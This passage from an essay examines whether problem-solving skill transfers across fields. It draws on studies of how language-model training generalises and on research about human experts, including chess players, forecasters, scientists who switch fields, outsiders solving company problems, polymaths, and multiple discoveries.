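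Skill sometimes failed to transfer even within mathematics. The same training raised the model's score on a set of standard problems from 56% to 76%, but its score stayed at almost zero on an arithmetic game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. Training on the game itself raised the game score from 1% to 77%.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the most systematic comparison in *When Domains Interact*. They used reinforcement learning to train copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, each on 5,000 problems from one of four fields, then tested each copy on all four. One field was logic, with problems about people who either always lie or always tell the truth, and another was puzzles of 36 other types. The table shows the change in percentage points.

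| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Every kind of training greatly improved the model's mathematics, but it improved at logic and puzzles mainly when trained on each one directly. Logic training barely helped with puzzles, though the two seem closely related.

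Training on logic problems about liars raised the mathematics score almost as much as training on mathematics problems did, even though the logic problems teach no algebra or geometry. Logic appears to transfer to mathematics extremely well, but we can also treat the logic training as an active control, like the other new activities in the experiments on music lessons. Seen that way, most of the gain from practising mathematics probably didn't come from learning mathematics. Both kinds of training may have taught the model to work through a problem in steps and state its answer clearly, which would help with almost anything it already knew how to do.

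The order of training mattered too. A copy trained only on science scored 38% on the science test. One trained on mathematics and then science scored 41%, but one trained on science and then mathematics scored 25%. Later training can undo the benefits of earlier training, so a single figure for transfer between two fields can be misleading.

### An attempt to reconcile the results

Cheng and colleagues tried to explain why these studies disagree. They gave Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B almost the same mathematics training that Huan and colleagues had used. After reinforcement learning, Qwen improved on eight of 14 tests outside mathematics and Gemma on four. The two models' scores often moved in opposite directions. Qwen's planning score rose from 54% to 66% while Gemma's fell from 69% to 65%. Qwen's score on using software tools fell from 31% to 23% while Gemma's rose from 43%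 to 53%.

The Qwen results didn't fully match the earlier study either. Huan and colleagues had found a slight improvement in following formatting instructions, from 69% to 70%, but Cheng and colleagues found a fall from 66% to 60%.

Their explanation is that a model has a stock of strategies and uses each with some probability. Reinforcement learning makes the strategies that work on the training problems more likely and the others less likely, and these preferences carry over to problems that the model represents in a similar way. In a simplified version, with training continued to its limit, the chance of choosing a strategy that works on a new problem becomes

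P(favoured and works) ÷ P(favoured)

where "favoured" means that training has strengthened the strategy for this kind of problem, and both probabilities are those the model had before training.

Suppose a model uses algebra on 50% of its attempts at a problem, exhaustive search on 30%, and a diagram on 20%. If mathematics training stops it from using diagrams but keeps the ratio of algebra to search the same, its use of search rises to 30 ÷ 80, or 37.5%. The same training therefore helps on a task that only search can solve and hurts on one that only a diagram can solve. A model that starts with different proportions will get different results.

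The theory also predicts that supervised fine-tuning will usually be narrower than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can preserve any strategy that works in training, while imitation strengthens only those the teacher used. If the teacher always used algebra, the student could lose search as well. This fits the results when Cheng and colleagues trained both models to imitate solutions by a larger Qwen model. The smaller Qwen got worse on ten of the 14 tests outside mathematics, and Gemma, whose usual strategies were presumably less like the teacher's, got worse on all 14.

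To look for the strategies directly, they collected 16 answers from Qwen to each of 240 questions before and after reinforcement learning, and had another language model group the answers by method. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.2 to 2.7. Training does seem to make a model use fewer strategies, at least on the mathematics, science and coding questions they examined.

But this doesn't show that a change of strategy caused the gains and losses elsewhere. We can use the theory to predict whether a score will rise only if we know which strategies training will favour and which the test requires. Cheng and colleagues didn't measure these in advance, so almost any mixture of gains and losses would fit, as it would with Thorndike and Woodworth's "identical elements". The strategy theory shows how one process could produce all the conflicting results, but it hasn't yet predicted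 any of them.

Some failures have little to do with reasoning. In one tool-use example, the trained Qwen model made the correct request but then invented the rest of the exchange and repeated the request, so it received no credit.

### Bringing out an ability or creating one

If training on mathematics improves a model's coding, the model may have learned something new from the mathematics, or it may only have become more likely to use coding skills it already had. A single score can't show which happened, because either change could raise the model's success rate on a problem from one attempt in ten to nine in ten.

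One way to test whether training adds new ability or only brings out existing ability is to give the model many attempts at each problem. Pass@1 is its average success rate on a single attempt, and Pass@1024 is the share of problems it solves at least once in 1,024 attempts. If training only brings out existing ability, Pass@1 should rise but Pass@1024 should not.

| Qwen3-14B-Base, before → after reinforcement learning on mathematics | Pass@1 | Pass@1024 |
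|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16% → 33% | 90% → 83% |
| AIME 2025 | 12% → 24% | 77% → 83% |
| BoxNet (planning how to move boxes) | 4% → 10% | 34% → 51% |

We can conclude little about Pass@1024 from the AIME results. Each year's test has 30 questions, and each change comes from only two of them. On the 2024 test, for instance, the model stopped solving one question that it had previously solved three times in 1,024 attempts and another that it had solved once. Some correct answers could also be lucky guesses. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one.

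BoxNet is better evidence because a model is unlikely to guess a complete plan. Gemma failed one BoxNet problem on all 1,024 attempts before the mathematics training and solved it on 749 afterwards. Its earlier success rate was very probably below 0.3%, so it effectively gained the ability to solve that problem.

Even this doesn't prove that training created a new strategy, since the model might already have had a successful one that it almost never used. Cheng and colleagues' comparison of methods has the same weakness. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a method that didn't appear in the original model's 16 answers to the same question. But if the original model used a method 5% of the time, there would be a 44% chance that none of its 16 answers used it.

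The distinction may also fail for long problems. Suppose a plan has five steps and a model gets each right 10% of the time. It will complete the plan about once in 100,000 attempts. If training raises its success on each step to 90%, it will complete the plan 59% of the time. The model could sometimes do each step before training, but its ability to finish the whole plan is effectively new.

### The role of pretraining

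A model that hasn't been pretrained has no hidden abilities for later training to bring out, so whatever it can do must come from that later training. In *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026) started with models whose parameters were random and fine-tuned them, with supervision, on millions of worked solutions in either mathematics or coding. They gave the same training to models pretrained on 18 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and to others pretrained on only 10 billion.

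The largest coding model without pretraining solved 51% of the problems on a competitive programming benchmark, while its fully pretrained counterpart solved 60%. The pretrained model had solved less than 10% before training on coding examples. A model can therefore gain considerable skill in a technical field almost entirely from examples in that field, so success on such benchmarks is weak evidence that it can reason about anything else.

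Almost none of this skill carried over. The mathematics models solved at most 0.4% of the coding problems, and the coding models solved at most 0.1% of a set of school mathematics problems. A lack of pretraining doesn't explain this, because the fully pretrained models did just as badly. Before its coding training, the largest of these solved 57% of the mathematics problems when the researchers searched its whole output for an answer, and 14% when they accepted only answers in the requested form. Afterwards it solved 0.1% in that form. Since it could solve many of these problems before, the coding examples must have erased or hidden that ability. The model may simply have answered the mathematics questions with programs.

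The experiment therefore shows how narrow a model trained by imitation can be, but not where generality comes from. Its results for brief pretraining are more useful here. Pretraining on ten billion tokens of general text, less than a thousandth of the usual amount, closed between 25% and 84% of the gap between no pretraining and full pretraining for most of the models. A coding model with 7 billion parameters, for example, scored 43% without pretraining, 50% after brief pretraining and 56% after full pretraining. General text apparently helped the models learn more from the same coding examples. Thorndike and Woodworth hadn't measured this kind of transfer, in which earlier training improves later learning. Some of the smaller models, though, did worse after brief pretraining than after none.

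Pretraining may also explain why transfer between fields is uneven. Yang and colleagues suggest that their model was pretrained on a lot of mathematics, some science and few logic puzzles, so almost any reinforcement learning could bring out its mathematical ability, while it had to learn logic from examples. Similarly, Hassid and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning needs a model that already solves some problems, because otherwise there are no successes to reward.

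This explanation fits the table of four fields well, but none of these studies tested it. Researchers could test it by pretraining several copies of a model on text with different amounts of logic, then giving them all the same mathematics training. If Yang and colleagues are right, the copies pretrained on more logic should improve more on the logic test.

### Small models and neighbouring fields

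Most of these experiments used open models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, many of them from the Qwen family. If Qwen models were trained on an unusual amount of mathematics, the results will overstate how easily training in other fields improves mathematical ability. The fields are also similar, since mathematics, coding and logic puzzles all have answers that a computer can check. For a model trained on mathematics, coding is a much smaller change of field than biology is for a mathematician.

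Companies also train their leading models on many fields together, which may produce more transfer than training on one field at a time. Hassid and colleagues leave that possibility for future work. The studies also disagree about how model size affects transfer. In Huan and colleagues' survey, models with 32 billion parameters lost less performance outside mathematics than similar models with 7 billion. Hu and colleagues found that as models got larger, gains in the field they were trained on grew faster than gains in other fields.

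## How experts perform outside their own field

Experts have years of practice, unlike the participants in most training experiments. In laboratory tests, they lose most of their advantage on problems outside their field, though some habits of reasoning carry over. Scientists who change subject usually produce less successful work, at least at first, but outsiders sometimes solve problems that specialists have failed to solve.

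### Memory for chess positions

In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) showed a master, a strong club player and a beginner chess positions from real games, with about 25 pieces on the board, for five seconds each and asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. The master put about 16 pieces back correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. When the pieces were on random squares, all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions, and the master was no better than the others.

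The usual explanation is that masters recognise familiar groups of pieces, such as a castled king behind its pawns, and remember each group as one item, much as the student who memorised digits remembered running times. *Recall of Random and Distorted Chess Positions* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) supports an earlier estimate that a master knows about 50,000 such groups. The skill doesn't fully transfer even to mirror images of real positions, which players in the study remembered less well although the pieces attack and defend one another as before.

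Three players are too few to rule out a small advantage on random boards. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, compared 13 experiments and found that the strongest players recalled more than the weakest in 12 of them. The gap was about one piece for every 400 points of chess rating on random boards, and about five pieces on real positions. (A player rated 400 points higher should score about ten points in every eleven games.) They suggest that a few familiar groups of pieces turn up on random boards by chance. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, found a similar advantage in other fields. These results aren't evidence that experts have better memories in general, because the random material still came from the experts' own fields.

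Gobet and Simon also wrote that the few studies of chess players' abilities outside chess had found them no better than other people. In one, from 1927, top masters did better than others only on tests involving chess material. The larger body of results in the first section is better evidence, and there chess players outscored non-players by half a standard deviation. Chess players are probably somewhat cleverer than average, but this doesn't explain their memory for chess positions.

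Mathematicians show a similar pattern. *Mathematical expertise* (Meier, Gross and colleagues, 2023) compared 115 people who had a degree in mathematics and still studied or worked in it with 109 people at the same level in subjects such as law and history. The mathematicians were better at finding many different solutions to mathematical problems. They were no better at thinking of unusual uses for a tin can or turning empty circles into drawings, even though they scored almost one standard deviation higher on a spatial reasoning test. However, the comparison group were experts too, so both groups could have become more creative in general through years of study.

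### Problems from someone else's field

*Problem-Solving Skill in the Social Sciences* (1983), by James Voss and colleagues, tested problem solving rather than memory. Participants had to imagine that they ran the Soviet ministry of agriculture and needed to improve harvests after several poor years. They included students, academic chemists, and political scientists who specialised in the Soviet Union.

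The specialists spent about a quarter of their answers working out what the problem was. They discussed the history of Soviet farming and what the government would allow, and often traced many symptoms to one cause. The students did almost none of this and went straight to a list of separate remedies, such as more fertiliser or better machinery. The chemists' answers were much more like the students' than the specialists'. Years of solving hard problems hadn't taught the chemists how to analyse this one.

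Nobody could test the proposals, so we know that the chemists answered differently from specialists, but not whether their policies would have failed. The chemists also had to rely on what they already knew, and with a month in a library they might have overtaken the students easily. Like most of the training experiments, this study measured immediate skill rather than speed of learning.

Schunn and Anderson (1999), in *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning*, found a way to separate knowledge of a subject from knowledge of method. They asked participants to test two rival theories of why people remember material better when they spread their study over several sessions. Participants designed experiments on a computer, which then supplied results. The participants were psychologists who studied memory, psychologists who worked on other topics, such as social behaviour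 or child development, and undergraduates.

Both groups of psychologists designed experiments that could help decide between the theories, and they used the theories to interpret the results. Many of the undergraduates did neither. The memory researchers also knew which variables were likely to matter and which settings would give an informative result. The other psychologists had therefore kept their general method but lacked a sense of what was worth trying.

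The study included only about ten psychologists, and social psychology is close to memory research. Both fields use experiments on groups of people, and their students learn similar statistics. The chemists in Voss's study were working much further from their own field. A mathematician who joined a group of biologists would probably be somewhere in between, able to spot a bad argument but not to tell which experiments would waste a year.

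### Forecasting

Skill at forecasting world events seems to hold across many topics. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the Good Judgment Project, which competed in forecasting tournaments run by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers estimated the probabilities of events such as elections, military clashes and changes in exchange rates, mostly within the next year.

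The researchers scored each forecast by its squared error. If you give an event a probability of 80%, the error is (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04, if it happens and 0.8², or 0.64, if it doesn't. The best forecaster is the one with the lowest average error over many questions, so confident people do well only if they are usually right.

Each year the researchers picked out roughly the best 2% of forecasters, whom they called superforecasters. Tetlock and Dan Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that about 70% kept their place the next year, whereas nearly all would have lost it if they had merely been lucky. No one could have specialized in everything the questions covered, so these people must have had something that helped on many topics.

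Part of superforecasters' lasting success came from the project putting them together in elite teams. But even before that, they tended to score higher than other volunteers on reasoning tests, to know more about politics and to be more willing to change their minds. Some of the skill can also be taught. In an earlier experiment by Mellers and colleagues, less than an hour of training in probability improved people's accuracy by about 10%, which fits the results of the statistics lessons described earlier.

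Specialists have surprisingly little advantage in forecasting political events. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 professional commentators and advisers over about two decades. They were hardly more accurate about their own specialities than about other subjects they followed. A chess master gets clear and frequent feedback on moves, while a specialist in Middle Eastern politics may wait years to learn whether a prediction was right, and then be able to explain away the result. Experts whose special knowledge gives them little advantage should perform about as well outside their field.

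The forecasting tournaments show that turning public information into a probability is much the same task whether the topic is oil or elections. They don't show that a superforecaster could design a vaccine, because someone making a discovery usually can't find most of what they need in the news.

### Scientists who change subject

Laboratory studies last an hour or two, while scientists who change subject may have years to learn the new one. The largest study of such changes, *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2021), covers 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015 and 1.7 million US patents. *Nature* published it in 2025 as *The pivot penalty in research*.

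To measure how far an author had moved, Hill and colleagues compared the journals that a new paper cited with those that the author's papers had cited over the previous three years:

pivot size = 1 − (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are lists of how often the old and new work cited each journal. The pivot is 0 if both cite the same journals in the same proportions, and 1 if they cite no journals in common. If an author used to cite journals A and B equally and now cites B and C equally, the pivot is 0.5. For patents, Hill and colleagues used official technology codes instead of journals.

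A paper counted as high-impact if its citations put it in the top 5% for its field and year. Of the papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4% were high-impact, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest pivots. This drop, called the pivot penalty, appeared in about 93% of scientific fields and 91% of patent classes.

Despite the large penalty, 2.2% of the papers by scientists who had moved about as far as the measure allows were still top papers, nearly half the average scientist's rate. Papers with larger pivots also tend to have more new co-authors, some of whom presumably already knew the new field, so these scientists didn't do this entirely by themselves.

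#### Whether moving causes the fall

Weaker scientists might change subject more often, perhaps because their earlier work was going badly. Hill and colleagues checked whether this explained the penalty, using a sample of papers from 2005 to 2010. When they compared all papers together, a complete pivot lowered the chance of a high-impact paper by 7.5 percentage points compared with no pivot. When they compared each author's papers only with one another, the drop was 4.1 points. So differences between the people who moved and those who stayed accounted for a little under half of the penalty in that sample.

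When a journal retracts a paper, scientists who had been building on it may have to work on something else. Scientists who had cited a paper several times before its retraction made larger pivots afterwards than similar scientists, by 0.037 on average, and their chance of a high-impact paper fell by 0.7 percentage points.

This supports the idea that changing direction does some harm, but it doesn't show how much. If the pivots caused the whole fall, a complete pivot would lower the rate by about 19 percentage points, more than four times the figure from comparing each author's own papers. A retraction probably hurts people in other ways too, for instance by wasting work they had already done. The same calculation for psychologists whose field had failed to replicate a result they relied on gives a drop of more than 100 percentage points, which is impossible. That estimate is very imprecise,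 but it also suggests that such shocks do more than make people change direction.

The COVID-19 pandemic gave many scientists a good reason to change fields at the same time. Physics World's *Thinking of switching research fields?* reports a comparison of 83,000 COVID-19 papers with 2.63 million others from 2020. COVID-19 papers had more impact than average, but those by authors from more distant fields had less than those by authors already working close to the subject. This penalty appeared in about 60% of fields for COVID-19 papers, compared with about 90% for the other papers. Working on an urgent and popular problem may offset some of the disadvantage of being new to a subject.

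The penalty for changing direction also appears in the first three years of a career, so the loss of decades of accumulated knowledge is probably not its only cause. Beginners who switch still have to learn a new literature, find new colleagues and guess which questions matter.

#### What the measure misses

The size of a pivot reflects the journals people cite, not the skills they use. One author in the study had written about the mathematics of urban crime and about how viruses spread through networks. The same author's paper on forecasting COVID-19 counted as a pivot of 0.95, close to the maximum. But burglaries and infections can both make further cases nearby more likely, and similar equations can describe them, so the author's methods may have changed little.

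The measure also covers only the previous three years of a scientist's work. Suppose a physicist moves to biology, publishes a mediocre first paper and makes a great discovery there ten years later. The first paper counts as a large pivot that did badly, and the discovery counts as a small pivot that did well. Her later success would make the penalty look larger, even though people who think skill transfers would predict that success. The study can measure what scientists lose when they first move, but it provides little evidence about how good they eventually become.

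*Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Kao and Reinstein, 2025) presents a review of the study for The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public evaluations of research. The reviewer praised the data but thought the study had neglected the benefits of pivoting. Other possible explanations for the results were that the rewards come later or that journals' preferences had changed. The reviewer also questioned measuring distance by journal instead of by field.

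Hill and colleagues can answer some of these objections. They still found a penalty when they measured distance across 154 broad fields and when they compared papers by the same author in the same journal. The possibility that recognition comes slowly is harder to dismiss. After retractions, the fall in high-impact papers was 1.1 points when they counted only the first two years of citations and 0.7 points when they counted all of them. Slow recognition would produce this difference, but retractions may also have reduced later citations to the authors' older work, which would make the long-run fall look too small.

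Citations are an imperfect measure of quality because they depend on whether other scientists notice a paper. A newcomer to a field has fewer colleagues there who will read their paper, so it could be as good as an insider's and still get fewer citations. Physics World quotes Dashun Wang, one of the study's leaders, as saying that changing direction is difficult and costly "at least initially". He suggests that institutions give people protected time to explore and pair them with established scholars in the new field.

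### Company problems put to outsiders

In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a reliable way to find longitude at sea. John Harrison, a carpenter and clockmaker, solved the problem by building a sufficiently accurate clock, though Isaac Newton, who advised on the prize, had expected the answer to come from astronomy. *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) uses this example to introduce a study of a modern version of such a contest.

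The company InnoCentive posted research problems online for other firms and offered prizes for solutions. Jeppesen and Lakhani studied 166 problems from 26 firms. Most of the firms had already tried and failed to solve their problems, sometimes for years. Up to 80,000 people had registered with the site. About 14,700 of them read at least one full problem, and 993 submitted a solution. The firms judged the entries without knowing who had written them, and declared 49 of the 166 problems solved.

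Some of the winners came from unexpected fields. One firm had consulted its own and outside toxicologists about a strange result in a drug study. *The Value of Openness in Scientific Problem Solving* (Lakhani, Jeppesen and colleagues, 2007) reports that a specialist in protein crystals solved the problem within weeks, using methods common in her field. The four winning solutions to another problem, about a polymer for use in food, came from an aerospace physicist, the owner of a small farming business, an expert in delivering drugs through the skin and an industrial scientist.

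To see whether this was typical, Jeppesen and Lakhani surveyed people who had submitted solutions and received 320 complete replies, including 39 from winners. They asked each person to rate how far the problem was from their expertise, from 1 (inside their field) through 4 (at its boundary) to 7 (outside it). After accounting for effort and other differences, they estimated that each step further from a person's expertise raised the odds of winning by 3.3%.

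This is thin evidence that outsiders solve problems better, though it is often cited as proof. The unadjusted correlation between distance and winning was 0.09, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero with 320 people. The adjusted result lost statistical significance when Jeppesen and Lakhani left out people who had worked in teams. The winners also weren't very distant from the problems' fields, and I calculate below how near they were from the published averages and correlation.

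Winners averaged about 3.3 on the scale and other entrants about 2.8, so the typical winner was still working just inside their own field.

The winners weren't general problem-solvers either. People who listed fewer scientific interests were, if anything, more likely to win. About 88% of winners won only once, and nearly three-quarters built on solutions that they or others had already developed. The crystal specialist succeeded because a problem that other people had classified as toxicology happened to need crystallography, her own speciality.

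### How both results can be true

Changing field could lower a scientist's chance of success and distance could still help on InnoCentive, because the two studies measured different groups. Hill and colleagues measured how people did on average after they moved, for whatever reason, while Jeppesen and Lakhani measured only people who had seen a problem, thought they could solve it and submitted an answer.

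Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose 100 insiders and 10,000 outsiders read a set of problems.

| | Insiders | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Read the problems | 100 | 10,000 |
| Submitted a solution | 20 | 40 |
| Won | 2 | 10 |
| Winners as a share of readers | 2% | 0.1% |
| Winners as a share of submissions | 10% | 25% |

Outsiders supply 10 of the 12 winning solutions, and an outsider's submission is more likely to win than an insider's. Yet an outsider picked at random is only one-twentieth as likely to solve a problem as an insider. Nearly all the outsiders realise they have nothing to offer and don't enter.

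Jeppesen and Lakhani statistically corrected for who chose to enter, but they had no ratings of how far the problems felt to those who stayed out. They warn that people who felt very far from a problem may never have taken part, and that success might fall again at greater distances. They also found that women were more likely to win than men, and suggest that women may have entered only when they were very confident. The same could be true of outsiders.

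The choice of problems also affects how well outsiders appear to perform. Suppose a firm has 1,000 problems, of which 900 can be solved with its field's usual methods and 100 need a method from another field. It gives each problem to five of its field's specialists. Each specialist has an independent 50% chance of solving an ordinary problem and no chance of solving one that needs an outside method. All five will fail on about 28 of the 900 ordinary problems and on all 100 of the others. If the firm then posts the unsolved problems online, 78% of them will need an outside method, compared with 10% of the original set. Outsiders would appear very capable on the posted problems even if insiders were far better at the firm's everyday work.

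Posting a problem widely also helps because people often don't notice when something they know applies, as the fortress experiment showed. A firm with a toxicology problem doesn't know that crystallography is relevant, and a crystallographer who never hears of the problem can't point it out. If thousands of people read the problem, only one has to notice the resemblance.

The pivot study is the better guide for the mathematician who moves to biology, because she will have to work on whatever biologists are doing. The InnoCentive results are more relevant if she stays in mathematics and looks for biological problems that resemble ones she has already solved.

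### Polymaths

People with great achievements in several fields seem to be the best evidence that problem-solving skill transfers. Researchers have studied whether eminent people in general have unusually broad interests. *Arts Foster Scientific Success* (Root-Bernstein et al., 2008) compared Nobel prizewinners in science with members of national academies and ordinary scientists. The prizewinners were the most likely to have a hobby in the arts or crafts, and nearly three times as likely as ordinary scientists.

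That comparison relies on biographies and similar records for the prizewinners and on a survey for the ordinary scientists. Biographers like to mention that a famous physicist played the violin, so differences in the records could account for some of the gap. The hobbies may also result from energy, money or a cultured upbringing. Even a real difference would be better evidence of broad interests than of exceptional skill in two fields, because playing the violin for pleasure takes far less skill than being a great violinist.

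In 1976 the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton reanalysed data on 301 historical figures and found that the more versatile ones tended to rank as more eminent. But the ranking was based on how much space biographical dictionaries gave each person. Someone who did notable work in three fields gives an editor more to write about, so versatility could raise a person's rank even if it didn't improve their work in any one field.

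John von Neumann is perhaps the strongest twentieth-century case of an expert succeeding in other fields. He took a degree in chemical engineering at about the same time as his doctorate in mathematics. In the 1920s he worked on the foundations of set theory and proved the first major theorem of game theory. In 1932 he published a rigorous mathematical account of quantum mechanics. He later wrote the founding book of game theory with the economist Oskar Morgenstern, helped design the explosive lenses of the plutonium bomb, described the layout that most computers still follow, and worked on early computer weather forecasts.

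Almost any of John von Neumann's contributions to different fields would have made him famous, and it is hard to believe his talent was specific to one subject. But he used mathematics in all of them. Physicists already had two successful theories of quantum mechanics that looked very different, and he gave them a common mathematical framework. In economics he worked with an economist, and at Los Alamos with physicists and explosives experts. His career is good evidence that exceptional mathematical ability is useful on any problem that can be put into mathematical form. Because he never tried experimental biology or writing novels, it is weaker evidence that he would have been great at either.

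We also know about von Neumann because he succeeded. If 1,000 great scientists try a second field and ten do great work in it, historians will write about the ten and mostly forget the rest. The failures we remember tend to be notorious. Linus Pauling, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on chemical bonds, spent much of his later life promoting large doses of vitamin C against cancer, but controlled trials of the pills at the Mayo Clinic found no benefit.

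We should expect a few polymaths even if abilities are only moderately correlated. If the correlation is 0.5, as in the first section's example, about 1.5% of people who are at least four standard deviations above average in mathematics are also at least that far above average in biology. In a country of 300 million, that is about 145 out of 9,500 people. There can therefore be many examples of polymaths even though more than 98% of outstanding mathematicians lack the same gift for biology.

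### The burden of knowledge

As the first section noted, Kaufman wondered whether polymaths are scarce because talent is specific or because each field now takes so long to learn. The economist Benjamin Jones, who also co-led the pivot study, argues for the second explanation in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009). As knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. People can respond by studying longer or by specializing more narrowly, and those who specialize then have to work in teams.

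Suppose it once took three years to reach the frontier of a subject and now takes ten. Someone who started at 18 could once have mastered three subjects by 27, but would now be 48 by then, with much less time left to discover anything. Polymaths would become rarer even if people were born with the same talents.

Jones tested his theory on US patents from the last quarter of the twentieth century and found three trends that it predicts. The age at which inventors received their first patent rose by about 0.6 years per decade. The average team grew by about 17% per decade. Inventors also became about 6% less likely per decade to switch to a different area of technology from one patent to the next.

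Larger teams may also partly reflect cheaper travel and communication, and employers may have come to reward specialists for other reasons. A good theory can replace many separate facts, so knowledge doesn't simply accumulate, and students now learn in a term what took Newton years to work out. The pivot study adds some independent support, since the penalty for moving grew steeper over time in 88% of scientific fields and 76% of patent classes.

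The amount a newcomer has to learn also varies between subjects, and it is smallest in new ones. When von Neumann began working on game theory in the 1920s, he had very little to read first. Anyone who enters the subject now has a century of results to learn.

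## How much breakthroughs depend on circumstance

Von Neumann proved the first major theorem of game theory in 1928, but the French mathematician Émile Borel had been publishing on the subject since 1921. If von Neumann had kept to set theory, someone else would probably have proved the theorem before long. Some sociologists think nearly all discoveries are like this and depend on whether a field is ready, not on who works in it. They seem to be right about discoveries that many people can see coming, but other discoveries depend much more on a particular person happening to work on them.

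### Lists of multiple discoveries

Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, Darwin and Wallace both thought of natural selection, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray brought applications for a telephone to the US Patent Office on the same day. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 such cases, which scholars now call multiples. Robert Merton, who helped found the sociology of science, later analysed 264. Simonton's list is the longest, with 1,434 cases. It took him a decade of searching by hand, as Li, Lin and Wu (2025) note in *Is Science Inevitable?*

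The argument from these lists goes roughly like this:

1. Two or more people have often made the same discovery independently.
2. If one of them hadn't made it, another would have.
3. So discoveries depend on the state of knowledge and not on particular people.

The third step covers all discoveries, but the first two cover only those on the lists. Merton tried to close this gap in 1961 with the hypothesis, quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". On this view, the discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining. One explanation is that scientists drop a problem when they hear someone has solved it. When they don't hear, they may solve it again, as happened with many results that the chemist Henry Cavendish never published.

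We can't tell from the lists whether Merton was right. As Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?*, they show only that multiples are possible, because the people who compiled them didn't try to count the discoveries that weren't multiples, so Simonton's 1,434 cases could come from 3,000 discoveries or three million.

Simonton (2018), in *Is isolation or networking the pathway to genius?*, argues that many cases don't belong on the lists of multiple discoveries. Some weren't independent, such as the lens free of colour distortion that John Dollond patented in 1758 after learning that Chester Moor Hall had already made one. Others weren't really the same discovery. Newton's calculus was much clumsier than Leibniz's, which is the version students learn today. And in more than a third of multiples, the first and last discoveries were at least ten years apart. Gregor Mendel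 found his laws of heredity in 1865, and three other scientists rediscovered them in 1900.

These are good reasons to doubt that a discovery has to come at a fixed time and in a fixed form, but weaker reasons to think that it needs a particular discoverer. If Newton had died in infancy, mathematicians would still have had Leibniz's calculus. Biologists almost entirely ignored Mendel's laws until others rediscovered them.

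Simonton also argues from the number of discoverers. If the state of knowledge made discoveries inevitable, he says, we should often see five or six people make the same one. In fact pairs outnumber all larger groups put together, and discoveries made once outnumber all the multiples. He says that the numbers closely fit a Poisson distribution, which describes how often something happens when there are many independent chances of it and each is small:

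P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!

Here P(k) is the share of possible discoveries that exactly k people make, and λ is the average number of people who make each one. If λ is 1, then 37% of possible discoveries have no discoverer, 37% have one, 18% have two, and 8% have three or more.

Simonton takes the fit as evidence that discovery is mostly chance. But even if chance determines whether any one scientist makes a discovery, someone may be almost certain to make it. If λ were 5, the distribution would still be Poisson, but people would miss fewer than 1% of possible discoveries. The recorded numbers also make λ look too small, because publication stops other people from finishing the same work. Simonton reports that the average gap between duplicate discoveries fell from about 86 years in the 16th century to about two in the 20th, which he attributes to faster communication. Duplicates may therefore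 be rare only because scientists read each other's work.

### Measuring how common multiples are

To measure the rate of multiples, researchers need a set of discoveries they didn't choose for being multiples. Clancy reviews several attempts. In 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom asked 1,947 mathematicians and scientists whether they had ever been scooped, meaning that someone else had beaten them to a result. 63% said it had happened at least once, and 1.2% said it had happened on their current project. If people were on average halfway through their projects, the risk is about 2.5% per project. The two figures are reasonably consistent, since a scientist with 40 projects and a 2.5% risk on each has a 64% chance of being scooped at least once.

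The best data come from biologists who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Journals require them to deposit each structure in a public archive before publication, and the archive keeps it secret until the paper appears, usually two to six months later. The archive therefore records cases in which two teams finished the same work without knowing about each other. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) found that just under 5% of the 67,297 structures in their sample were part of such a race. In 2.9% of projects, a rival team's structure came out first.

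In one of these races, a team at Leiden University collected its data seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine. But the Irvine team deposited its structure a week before the Leiden team did and published it in *Science*. The Leiden paper appeared in a less prestigious journal.

Clancy describes two other attempts. Painter and colleagues (2020) looked for technical terms new to evolutionary medicine and checked whether more than one paper had introduced each term in the same year. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds (2020) counted disputes over who had invented something first, which US law used to require the patent office to settle.

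| Study | What counted as a multiple | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hagstrom | A rival published first | about 2.5% of projects |
| Hill and Stein | A rival's structure came out first, after both teams had finished | 2.9% of projects |
| Painter and colleagues | Two papers introduced the same term in one year | 5.6% of terms |
| Ganguli and colleagues | Two applicants claimed the same invention | 0.02% of patent applications |

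The rate for new terms is probably too high, because some authors introduced the same term in two of their own papers. The rate for patents may be too low, because an inventor who learns of a rival's application may never file one.

Hill and Stein's 2.9% also understates how often teams pursue the same discovery, because it covers only the last few months of a project. They separately identified teams that had collected their data but not yet deposited a structure when a rival's came out. Races with the necessary dates included 1,778 of these early defeats and 979 late ones. If those proportions hold generally, rivals overtake about 8% of projects at some stage after data collection. Even that estimate excludes teams that gave up without depositing anything.

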